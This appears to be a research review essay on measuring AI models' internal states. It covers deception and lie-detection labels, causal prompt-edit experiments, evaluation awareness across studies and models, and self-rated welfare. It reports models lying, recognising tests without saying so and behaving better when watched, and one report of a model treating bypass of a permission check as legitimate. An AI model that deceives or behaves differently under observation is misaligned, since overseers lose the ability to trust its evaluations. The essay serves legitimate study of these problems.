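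Training a model to state a falsehood also doesn't guarantee that it is lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might instead have changed its mind, or have learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that existing model organisms often fail this requirement, which makes earlier lie-detection results, good or bad, hard to interpret. They built 13 new model organisms and verified the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning.

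A researcher who adds a vector to a model's activations knows exactly what was added and can test, for example, whether the model reports it. But the vector may be stronger than anything the model produces by itself, or may lack the other activity that normally accompanies it. Researchers can also choose a set of features and generate artificial data from them, so they know which features a sparse autoencoder should recover. An autoencoder that fails this test is unlikely to do better on a language model, but one that passes may still fail there if real activations are structured differently.

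### Can anyone label a response as deceptive?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack reliable labels for *strategic deception*, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Because this definition refers to beliefs and aims, a misleading statement isn't enough to meet it. They give the example of a dog that whines as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. An experimenter could find out more by testing whether the dog still whines when the owner is obviously sceptical. A label for strategic deception likewise depends on what a model would do in other situations, which a single transcript doesn't show.

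Many test sets give a model a role with a reason to deceive. One prompt from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of how readily models lie, makes the model a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House. The prompt states that a breach has occurred, and the president then asks the agent whether there has been one. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, and its answer also described the agent's rigid posture and steady gaze. The benchmark counts this response as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in this situation, because it wrote the answer like a scene in a novel.

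Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether MASK prompts were likely to occur in real use. Three of the four rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts taken from real applications. When asked for the most likely job of the person who wrote a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered AI safety researcher or AI engineer. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these questions may have prompted the models to assess realism when they had not already done so.

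A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) stated that Gemini was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. It was easier when the prompt told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen. After a MASK prompt, telling Gemini to stop roleplaying almost always restored its usual identity. If the plain statement did change what Gemini believed about itself, "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake, but a researcher who had recorded Gemini's earlier answer as its belief would have labelled the claim a lie.

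Smith and colleagues trace these ambiguities to the general difficulty of inferring beliefs from behaviour when goals are also uncertain. We can usually infer what an animal believes from its behaviour because we have a fair idea of what it wants, such as food, safety or a mate. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, so several combinations can explain the same behaviour. We might catch a person lying when their actions contradict their words, but a chatbot that only converses does nothing except make statements. If two of its statements conflict, nothing else it does shows which one it believes.

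One reply is to ignore intent and label only lies. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) does this, defining lying as generating statements the model believes to be false. For many plain facts, researchers can find out what a model believes by asking in different words and contexts. Some lies also occur without anyone planting them for an experiment. For example, Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge but were trained to suppress it.

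Smith and colleagues think this target is easier but has some of the same problems. A false sentence in a novel isn't obviously a lie, and a model that is keeping up a lie will not answer follow-up questions honestly, so researchers have to assume that it still believes what it said elsewhere. These objections are serious for the secret service agent but much weaker for the Tiananmen case, where the model isn't playing a role and nothing in the question gives it a reason to change its beliefs about history.

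Labels can also come from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, few people would dispute labelling it deceptive. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write about it, so a detector that only responds to written mentions of deception could get a perfect score. Cooney and colleagues' models have a milder form of this limitation, because a belief can be verified in the written reasoning only if it appears there.

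Researchers could also spend more on labelling. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* argues that people can detect lies with enough effort, though examining one coding transcript in detail could cost thousands of dollars. The extra spending helps when the transcript contains evidence that is hard to find, but not when the whole transcript fits both deception and play-acting.

Some people question whether that last distinction makes sense for a language model. Before developers train it to be an assistant, a model can imitate almost any kind of writer and has no character of its own to return to. Later training may only make one character more likely than the others. On this view, the important question for safety is whether the model would drop a deceptive role if the stakes became real. This is clearer than asking whether the model is sincere, because it calls for a prediction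 about behaviour. But testing that prediction requires stakes that the model takes to be real, and the MASK results suggest that these are hard to fake.

Finally, a detector might learn from easy cases and then work on hard ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they point out that without labelled hard cases nobody could tell whether it worked. Results on lies are discouraging. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open models had produced. The detectors barely beat models that had only been instructed to look for lies when tested on unfamiliar kinds of cases. The research group EleutherAI reviewed a contest for lie detectors and noted that most of the lies in it were factual claims that a judge could check without understanding anyone's goals.

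Lies about checkable facts can be labelled well enough to count if someone first tests what the model believes about those facts. Labelling a response "deceptive" also requires knowing what the model was trying to do, which no method can yet establish.

### Measuring what happens when the prompt changes

Researchers can avoid disputes about what a model believes by asking what it would have done with a different prompt, because they can run the model again and check. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system that does this automatically for thousands of behaviours.

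In one case, someone had asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the two parameters to a and b, without changing what the function does, the mistake occurred in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused it.

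CHIVE starts from a large set of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours. For each behaviour it writes a yes-or-no question that a separate model can answer from a single response. The question stays fixed while an agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, samples 30 new responses each time and measures how much the behaviour's rate changes. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and CHIVE discards weak investigations.

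The experiments yield claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims in between. The false claims are plausible, since the agent had thought each one worth testing. After removing vague explanations, results that didn't repeat and edits that changed several things at once, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

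They used these claims to test tools that read activations. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, saw the transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also consult one tool up to five times. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second tool was Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' activation verbaliser, and the third was a sparse autoencoder, which gave the 15 strongest features at each chosen token with a short description of each. The AUROC for three different predictors was as follows:

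| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and activation verbaliser | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of consultations and tokens per consultation, but Opus 4.8's AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

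The predictors did use the tools' output. With the verbaliser, Opus 4.8 answered more often that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. In one case, Gemma had to look up the goals of an unnamed streamer on the video site Twitch and filled in "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

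The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. In a sample of 479 true claims, a judge found only three for which a description explicitly said that the prompt caused the behaviour. Weaker hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to a prediction from the transcript raised the AUROC by just 0.001, because the transcript already contained most of the same information.

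All three tools had done well on model organisms. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because narrow training leaves unusual content in the activations. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, an investigator can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of a behaviour is usually in the prompt, so looking for concepts absent from the prompt would not reveal it. If they are right, detectors will tend to be less sensitive in ordinary use than on model organisms.

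Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. Each model improved, but the other model predicted that behaviour just as well after training on the same data, so there was no sign that either model used private information about itself.

CHIVE's ground truth shows which part of a prompt changed the model's behaviour, but not what the model represented at the time. A tool could correctly detect that a model recognises a test and still score nothing on CHIVE, either because the transcript already made this obvious or because recognising the test didn't affect the behaviour. CHIVE also can't assess steering, since Karvonen and colleagues allowed the predictors only to read activations. Intervening would have come too close to running the experiment. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd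 choices in stories. Nobody has an edit that removes a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested without changing anything else in the prompt.

In a summary for Anthropic's research blog, Karvonen and colleagues apply this to the reports that the company publishes with new models. One example of a claim in these reports is that a model viewed getting around a permission check as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it thought the step was wrong, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such claims as suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention. They also note that most of these reports don't compare the tool's findings with what a careful reader could learn from the transcript alone, so it is usually unclear how much the tool added.

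### Comparing groups that should differ

A *known-groups test* requires less knowledge than any of these methods, because the researcher only needs to know that the state should be more common in one group than in another, not whether it is present in any particular response. Cronbach and Meehl's comparison of patients diagnosed with anxiety and "normal" people was a test of this kind. Much of the evidence for natural language autoencoders, the systems that activation verbalisers belong to, takes the same form.

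Smith and colleagues asked a model who was likely to have written a prompt. If the answer "AI safety researcher" is a sign that the model recognises a test, it should be more frequent for MASK prompts than for prompts from real applications, and it was. Equal rates would have been good reason to reject the measure.

Passing is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how good the measure is. Even with equal error rates in both groups, the observed difference is the real difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. If a detector flags 20 percentage points more responses in one group, it could be perfect and the real difference 20 points, or the factor could be 0.5 and the real difference 40 points. The test can't distinguish these cases, because the researcher knows the direction of the real difference but not its size.

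The groups may also differ in other ways. MASK prompts are more dramatic than most instructions to a working chatbot, so a measure that responds only to drama would pass. A researcher can check for this by adding equally dramatic requests that aren't tests, such as a novelist asking for a tense scene under the White House, and undramatic tests, such as arithmetic questions from a benchmark. A measure of test recognition should be low for the novelist's requests and high for the arithmetic questions.

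## Does the rate at which models say they are being tested track whether they represent it?

The best-known count of this kind is the rate of *verbalised evaluation awareness*, the share of a model's responses that mention being tested. This rate would be a good measure of recognition if models nearly always mentioned a test when they recognised one. If they mentioned only some of the tests they recognised, the rate could still rank models correctly, provided that this share was the same for every model.

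### How a judge produces the rate

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, 2026) used a judge that returns a verdict, a category and a supporting quotation for each reasoning trace. A trace counts as verbalizing evaluation awareness if the verdict is "Yes" and the category is "test". For analyses that needed the exact passage, they also discarded labels whose quotation didn't match the trace, which excludes evidence the judge invented.

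Heidari and colleagues tested how much the judge's instructions matter by having GPT-5.4 score the same 30,000 outputs under two rubrics. The first was the scale from 0 to 3, which defines every score and includes an instruction to choose the lower one when in doubt. The second ran from 0 to 100 and defined only the two ends. For the fine-tuned Olmo models, GPT-5.4 gave a positive score to 3–6% of outputs under the first rubric and 57–67% under the second.

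Most of the extra flags were mistakes. In one prompt, Qwen3-8B played a supermarket manager whose boss wanted him to blame a closure on the safety of the area instead of on money. The model reasoned about how to stick to the boss's story and never mentioned a test, but its output scored 95 out of 100 on the second rubric. Heidari and colleagues read 80 outputs that had scored 0 on the first rubric and at least 75 on the second, and only 4 of them explicitly referred to evaluation.

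Two rubrics can also give similar rates while flagging mostly different outputs. For Qwen3-8B, the two rubrics gave rates of 5.4% and 3.1%, but the published agreement figures imply that only about a dozen of the 3,000 outputs received a positive score under both.

Settings unrelated to the judge's rubric may also affect these rates. In the experiment just described, Heidari and colleagues let the models write up to 1,024 tokens and sampled each token at random from the model's probabilities. The rate was 5.4% for Qwen3-8B and 3.2% for Olmo3-7B. In a later experiment on MASK prompts, they allowed 2,048 tokens, always took the most probable token and slightly reworded the introduction to the judge's instructions. The order of the two models reversed, with rates of 2.7% for Qwen3-8B and 6.5% for Olmo3-7B.

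The measured rate also depends on how many responses are drawn per prompt. Aranguri, in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, reports about a 97% chance that at least one of 100 responses to a prompt mentions a test. If every response to every prompt had the same chance of a mention, a chance of 3.4% would be enough to produce this figure, since 1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97. The model may recognise almost every test and seldom say so, but a judge that wrongly flags 3.4% of responses would produce the same figure even if no response mentioned a test.

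### How developers and outside evaluators have used it

The rate at which models say they are being tested became prominent in 2025 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports a rate of 10–15% for Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's behavioural audits, against 1–3% for earlier models. In some tests that tempt a model to misbehave, Sonnet 4.5's rate was over 80%. Since one model's rate can vary this much between tests, a change from one release to the next means little unless the developer used the same prompts. Transformer reported in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* that, according to the *system card* (the document a developer publishes about a new model), Sonnet 4.5 "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation".

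Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the system card, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the set contained many variants of three extreme scenarios, such as an opportunity for blackmail, and the model had often remarked that they were tests. Because the variants were so similar, Anthropic expected the model to recognise the others as tests too, even when it didn't say so. Similarly, Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

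Researchers also use the rate to qualify reports of improved behaviour. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) describes an experiment in which training against scheming cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o4-mini from 8.7% to 0.3%. Over the same training, the rate at which the model said it was being tested rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. Some of the improvement might therefore come from the model recognising more of the tests.

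If a model writes "this is probably a safety test" and the judge has read it correctly, we have direct evidence that the model was processing that possibility, so a high rate is useful. A low rate gives much less information. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, acknowledges that the model can often tell tests from real use even when it doesn't say so. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 separately reports that verbalised awareness was significantly higher than in earlier models, that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that the effects on behaviour were modest so far.

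### Less recognition or less talk about it

A new model may have a lower rate than its predecessor on the same prompts because it recognises fewer tests, or because it mentions fewer of those it recognises.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 in two ways. Donnelly and colleagues give its figures, from the Opus 4.6 system card:

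| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated without a question | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

A reader would conclude from the first row alone that recognition had fallen by about four-fifths, and from the second alone that it had more than tripled. If we treat the answers as the truth, and assume that the model also identified every case it mentioned unprompted when asked about it, unprompted mentions had a sensitivity of 88% for Opus 4.5 and only 5% for Opus 4.6.

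The question itself raises the possibility of a test, though, so the answers can't be treated as ground truth. Opus 4.6 may just be better at working out the answer when asked, without having thought about it during the task. These figures therefore don't prove that recognition during the task increased, but they are reason enough not to read the drop from 11.0% to 2.3% as good news without further evidence.

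Models may stop mentioning tests for several reasons. Mowshowitz predicts that later versions of Opus will recognise more tests but mention fewer, partly for strategic reasons and partly because the fact will be too obvious to state. If models leave out what is obvious, they might mention tests most often when they are unsure, and the rate could fall whether tests become more realistic or less. Training against a monitor of the model's text can also make that text a less reliable sign of the model's internal state.

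Instructions in the prompt also affect how often models say they are being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports near-zero verbalised awareness in most open models on scenarios that tempt them to misbehave. When the researchers removed system-prompt instructions to reflect on one's own thinking, awareness disappeared even in capable models. If awareness was again measured by what the models wrote, they may still have recognised the situation but stopped commenting on it.

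### A model that reveals recognition in its code

To separate recognising a test from talking about it, researchers need a sign of recognition other than what the model says. A researcher at the UK AI Security Institute used the type hints mentioned earlier. Other researchers had trained a version of Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B, an open reasoning model, on invented documents stating that evaluators like Python type hints and that ordinary users prefer simpler code. The documents gave the model a reason to add hints if it thought it was being tested.

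The researcher gave this model coding problems, telling it in some prompts that someone was testing its abilities before release and in others that it was now helping real users. A judge read each response for explicit mentions of a test, and a program checked the code for hints. Before the extra training, the model used hints in about 11–12% of responses under both kinds of prompt, so the prompts alone didn't cause them.

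With reasoning switched on, the trained model used hints in about 70% of responses to the test prompt and 12% of responses to the deployment prompt. Nearly all of the extra hints appeared in responses that also mentioned the test. On this evidence alone, how often the model says it is being tested would seem an excellent measure of whether it represents being tested.

The researcher then told the model to answer immediately, without reasoning. Hints fell to about 25% under the test prompt, compared with 11% under the deployment prompt, and the model almost stopped mentioning the test. It had mentioned the test with nearly every extra hint when it reasoned, but with hardly any when it didn't, although the prompt announced the test in both cases. A developer who compared the results with and without reasoning by how often the model mentioned the test would conclude that it no longer recognised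 the test, even though a 14-point gap in behaviour remained between the two prompts.

In a third experiment, the researcher took responses that mentioned the test and resampled them, up to 20 times, until the model produced one that didn't mention it. If the mentions had caused the hints, the share of responses containing hints should have dropped to about the usual 10%, but about half of the resampled responses still contained hints. The result was similar whether the model started again from the beginning or from just before the first mention.

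Redrawing left more hints than switching reasoning off did. The researcher suggests that a test can have an effect through reasoning that doesn't mention it. For example, a model might write about "professional coding standards" because it has noticed it is being evaluated. A judge that looks for explicit mentions would miss this, even though the relevant text is in the trace.

All of these results depend on the assumption that only awareness of a test raises the use of type hints. The original model's equal rates support that assumption, but only for a model that hasn't been trained on the documents. Those documents mention evaluators and type hints together thousands of times, so the trained model may have learned to produce hints whenever the word "evaluation" is nearby, without representing its own situation as a test. An ordinary user's request for a script that grades school exams could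 check this. If the trained model used more hints there too, hints would be a poor sign of awareness.

The size of the effect also depends on how the prompts are worded. The researcher chose the pair of prompts with the biggest gap, and most other wordings produced much smaller ones. The experiment shows that a model's behaviour can keep responding to a test after the model stops mentioning it, but the percentages probably don't apply to other models or prompts.

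A replication by Montoya, Haskins and Adams, *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, confirms both points. They resampled the reasoning of two models with the type-hint habit until their monitor detected no mention of a test. Type hints were still more common in test-like prompts than in deployment-like ones, by 7.0 percentage points in a Nemotron model and 65.3 points in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. The rate of detected mentions was therefore zero in both models, although the test's effect on behaviour was slight in one and very large in the other.

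Montoya and colleagues also trained probes on non-coding contrasts between tests and deployment. On text the models generated after the mentions were gone, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen3.5. So the activations still differed between the two kinds of prompt, although the probes may have detected differences in wording as well as the models' recognition of a test.

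Donnelly and colleagues' model writes § when it recognises a test, so recognition can be recorded even when the model doesn't say it is being tested. Across 3,176 prompts, they checked whether the § appeared where the original Qwen3.5-27B mentioned a test. The rank correlation was 0.42, a moderate association, for remarks that a prompt resembled a test question, and −0.09 for remarks that someone intended to evaluate the model.

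The rates were far apart. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, the original model called the prompt a test question in 34.5% of responses, while the trained model wrote § in 99.7%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the original model mentioned an intention to evaluate it in 14.0% of responses, while the trained model wrote § in 5.0%. The § is also only a proxy for whether the model represents being tested, and training may have tied it too closely to exam formats. But format alone can't explain the MMLU rate, since § appeared in only 0.1% of MMLU responses when the system prompt stated that this was not an evaluation.

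### Probes and remarks on the same prompts

Heidari and colleagues looked for the same mismatch in six open models that nobody had trained to signal recognition. The models had 7 to 49 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Nemotron families. For each layer of each model, the researchers built a probe from the 16 pairs of prompts described earlier. They tested each probe on 100 prompts from MASK and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and repeated the test ten times with new prompts.

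The activations of all six models contained some information that separates these tests from ordinary conversations. In each model, the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.7 in at least one layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5. Other layers did much worse, and some in the Olmo models fell below chance. In the Nemotron model, the probe worked only in the earliest layers, where little processing has happened, so it may have depended on wording.

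The models seldom said they were being tested. Heidari and colleagues drew three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and the judge gave a score of 0 to at least 93.9% of every model's outputs. They then compared the judge's score with the probe's reading on each prompt. If both track whether the model recognises a test, the score should be higher where the reading is more test-like.

The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree in rank order, stayed below 0.19 in absolute value for every model and layer. The baseline was the highest correlation from ten random directions at each layer. In four of the six models, the probe's best layer did worse than the baseline's. The exceptions were Qwen3-32B, with 0.188 against 0.134, and Olmo3-7B, with 0.159 against 0.124. Reading the probe at the last token of the response, after the model had written the text that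 the judge scored, didn't help.

Even an excellent probe can't correlate strongly with the judge when almost every output scores 0. Calculating how high the correlation could have been would therefore help test Heidari and colleagues' conclusion that the probe and the judge track different signals.

Let p be the share of outputs that score above 0, and ignore the small differences among positive scores. The correlation is highest if those outputs are exactly the ones with the most test-like probe readings. It then equals

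√(3p(1 − p))

For Olmo3-32B, p is 0.061 and the maximum is 0.41. For Nemotron, where only 5 of 3,000 outputs scored above 0, it is 0.07.

That maximum is still too generous, because it requires the model to mention every test that it recognises most clearly and no others. Suppose instead that Olmo3-32B recognises a test in 80% of the MASK prompts, which are all tests after all, and mentions only some of them at random. Of 3,000 outputs, 2,400 come from recognised tests. The 183 outputs with positive scores are all among these, so the model mentions 7.6% of the tests it recognises. Now imagine a perfect detector that outputs 1 when the model recognises a test and 0 when it doesn't. If π is the share of prompts that the model recognises as tests, the detector's correlation with the judge is

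√( p(1 − π) / ((1 − p)π) )

With π = 0.8, this comes to only 0.13. The same calculation for all six models gives:

| Model | Outputs scored above 0 | Highest possible correlation | Perfect detector if the model recognises 80% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | 6.10% | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.43% | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.27% | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.23% | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.30% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
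| Nemotron3-49B | 0.17% | 0.07 | 0.02 |

In this scenario, a perfect detector for Qwen3-32B would correlate less strongly with the judge than the best random direction did. The comparison with the baseline therefore can't show that the probes fail to detect recognition. They may fail to, and the real share of recognised tests is unknown. If Olmo3-32B recognised only half of the prompts, a perfect detector would reach a correlation of 0.25, and a result near the baseline would be evidence against the probe.

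The experiment does show that a developer can't substitute one measure for the other on individual prompts. To find out whether the two are related, researchers could draw perhaps 100 responses per prompt, which would remove most of the randomness, and compare the share that mention a test with the probe's output. They could also include prompts that range from obvious tests to ordinary requests, so that recognition varies more.

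### Steering and training stages

Heidari and colleagues next added the probe direction to the activations of four of the models. Pushing towards the evaluator side raised the average judge score by up to 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B, from starting values below 0.1. The effect on Qwen3-32B was irregular, and the model sometimes produced empty answers. Pushing the other way didn't consistently lower the score, because it was already near its minimum.

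This shows that adding the direction can make a model talk about tests, but not that ordinary differences along it determine when the model does so. At a strength of 1, the added vector is as long as the model's average activation, which is a very large change. And because the direction came from prompts that mention an "AI evaluator", adding it might have much the same effect as putting those words in the prompt.

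The Olmo developers also published earlier versions of their models, so Heidari and colleagues could follow both measures through training. The share of outputs that scored above 0 was:

| Stage | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50% | 0.90% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.73% | 3.37% |
| After training on preferred answers | 2.50% | 3.83% |
| After training to reason | 3.23% | 6.10% |

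Probes on the base models could already separate tests from ordinary conversations. They improved after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. The probe directions at the last three training stages were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 (1 means the same direction). The base models' directions differed more from the later ones, with a similarity of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger.

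Up to fine-tuning, the probe results and the rate of remarks about being tested changed together. However, the base models answered without a separate reasoning stage and so had less opportunity to comment on a test, which weakens the evidence that the remarks track what the models represent. In the last step, the rate of these remarks for Olmo3-32B rose from 3.83% to 6.10%, while the probe direction hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that the model had learned to say more about what it already represented, although a single linear probe could have missed a change elsewhere in the activations.

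Feng and colleagues found a similar late rise in Olmo on two collections of harmful requests. Olmo said it was being tested about as often after the second stage of fine-tuning as after the first, and substantially more often after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They also found that the number of neurons linked to awareness increased, but they identified these neurons by comparing sentences that mention a test with other sentences, so the neurons may reflect talk about tests as much as recognition of being tested.

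### Whether mentioning a test changes behaviour

In a May 2026 study, researchers tested whether mentions of a test change the answers of eight open reasoning models. They used 500 items from each of four benchmarks covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions.

One experiment inserted a sentence about being evaluated a third of the way through a reasoning trace and let the model continue. The control was an inserted reflective sentence unrelated to evaluation. A second experiment cut the trace just before its first mention of a test and resampled the rest until no mention appeared. A third analysis compared responses that spontaneously mentioned a test with responses to the same prompt that didn't.

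Inserting the sentence a third of the way through barely changed the answers, and removing natural mentions had only slight effects. Spontaneous mentions were associated with shifts of at most 3.7 percentage points, mainly on the safety benchmark. Inserting the sentence at the start had a larger effect, moving political answers 11.3 points towards a noncommittal position. The researchers suggest that a model settles on its answer early and mentions the test afterwards.

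According to Bharadwaj's summary, a parallel project by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute concluded instead that newer open models mention tests more often, and that this inflates their measured safety. The May study's researchers object that the causal evidence for this view comes from one model on one benchmark.

However, their averages may hide effects. On the political benchmark, GPT-OSS-120b moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers, while other models that changed became noncommittal. These shifts partly cancel out in the average. The models also already behaved badly only rarely on the safety and alignment benchmarks, so awareness could not have improved their behaviour much.

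Mentions of a test can also differ in how they affect the model's behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. On a set of safety prompts, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often after the first kind of remark than after the second. If a judge counted both as awareness, the overall association between awareness and safety would depend on the proportion of each.

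These results on text do not rule out an effect of recognition itself. In the May study, models often wrote about the test again after the researchers cut the mention, which suggests that the cause of the remark remained. Interventions on activations have produced larger changes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the Sonnet 4.5 system card, describes how suppressing features for fake or suspicious content lowered verbalised awareness and increased misaligned behaviour. For Opus 4.6, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as finding modest increases, mainly in cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse.

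Feng and colleagues tried to estimate how much of such an effect comes from the model saying it is being tested. They held 5,000 neurons in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, at their average values for text that doesn't mention tests. The model almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals also fell among responses that wouldn't have mentioned a test anyway, and the loss of mentions explained only 4–10% of the total decrease in refusals.

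The same neurons also directly make the model more likely to refuse. When Feng and colleagues preserved that effect, about half of the lost refusals came back, while mentions of tests stayed rare. The experiment could therefore have made the model less cautious without making it less aware of the test. The rest of the decrease in refusals may involve unspoken awareness, but Feng and colleagues could check that only with another probe, whose score did fall.

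## Do a model's numerical ratings of its own state measure that state?

Researchers who can't read a model's activations can still ask it to rate its own state numerically. They ask how confident it is in an answer, give it mood questionnaires written for humans, or ask it to rate its sentiment. For its 2026 welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran about 50 automated interviews on each of 17 aspects of the model's situation, such as its lack of long-term memory. After each interview, the model rated its sentiment about that aspect on a 7-point scale. The ratings were "mildly negative" in 43.2% of cases, neutral in 20.9%, "mildly positive" in 33.8% and more extreme in the other 2.1%. Counting the mildly negative ratings as negative therefore raises the negative share from at most 2.1% to at least 43.2%.

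Researchers can check a confidence rating against the facts. If a model gives 100 quiz answers a confidence of 80%, about 80 of them should be right. But researchers have no correct answers to compare with a model's rating of how happy it was.

To measure a model's state, a rating, like any other proxy, has to depend on that state and be specific to it. Asking for the rating also shouldn't change that state. Martorell and Bianchi cite research in which asking people to report an emotion changed their physiological response to it.

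### Ratings and probes in the same conversations

Martorell and Bianchi tested these conditions in eight open models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty of the topics were everyday matters, such as buying a used car. Martorell and Bianchi wrote the other forty to bring out particular states. In one, the user's job application had failed again.

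The researchers built probes for wellbeing (sad or happy), interest (bored or interested), focus (distracted or focused) and impulsivity (planning or impulsive). For the wellbeing probe, each model answered 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, once when told to be happy and once when told to be sad. The probe direction came from the difference between the average activations on the two sets of answers.

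Martorell and Bianchi checked the probes in two ways. First, they steered the models in opposite directions along each probe and had another model pick which of two responses sounded, for example, happier or more interested. It picked the intended response in 63% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and concept, with a median of 82%. Second, they told each model in the middle of a conversation to respond, for example, as happily as possible or the opposite, then deleted the instruction and read the probe on the new response. The probe scores differed in the expected direction in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was significant in 31.

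At every turn, Martorell and Bianchi asked the model for each rating, from 0 to 9, in a copy of the conversation, so that the question couldn't affect later turns. They read the probe twice, first as an average over the model's latest response before the question, and then at the token where its answer begins.

The average ratings for all four concepts rose over the ten turns, by 0.30 to 0.86 points. But the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell, by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.) Only the probe scores for impulsivity rose along with the ratings. Much of the change in probe scores happened between the first and second turns, and without the first turn the fall in focus was no longer significant.

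Ratings and probes could still agree within a turn. At turn five, for example, the conversations with the highest wellbeing scores might also have the highest happiness ratings. After adjusting for the trend over turns, Martorell and Bianchi found a significant positive association before the question in 13 of the 32 combinations. In those 13, the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14. After the question, 19 combinations had a significant positive association, and the probe explained an average of 13.6%, or a correlation of about 0.37. Both averages leave out the combinations with no clear positive association, so they overstate the agreement across all 32.

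### What the question changed

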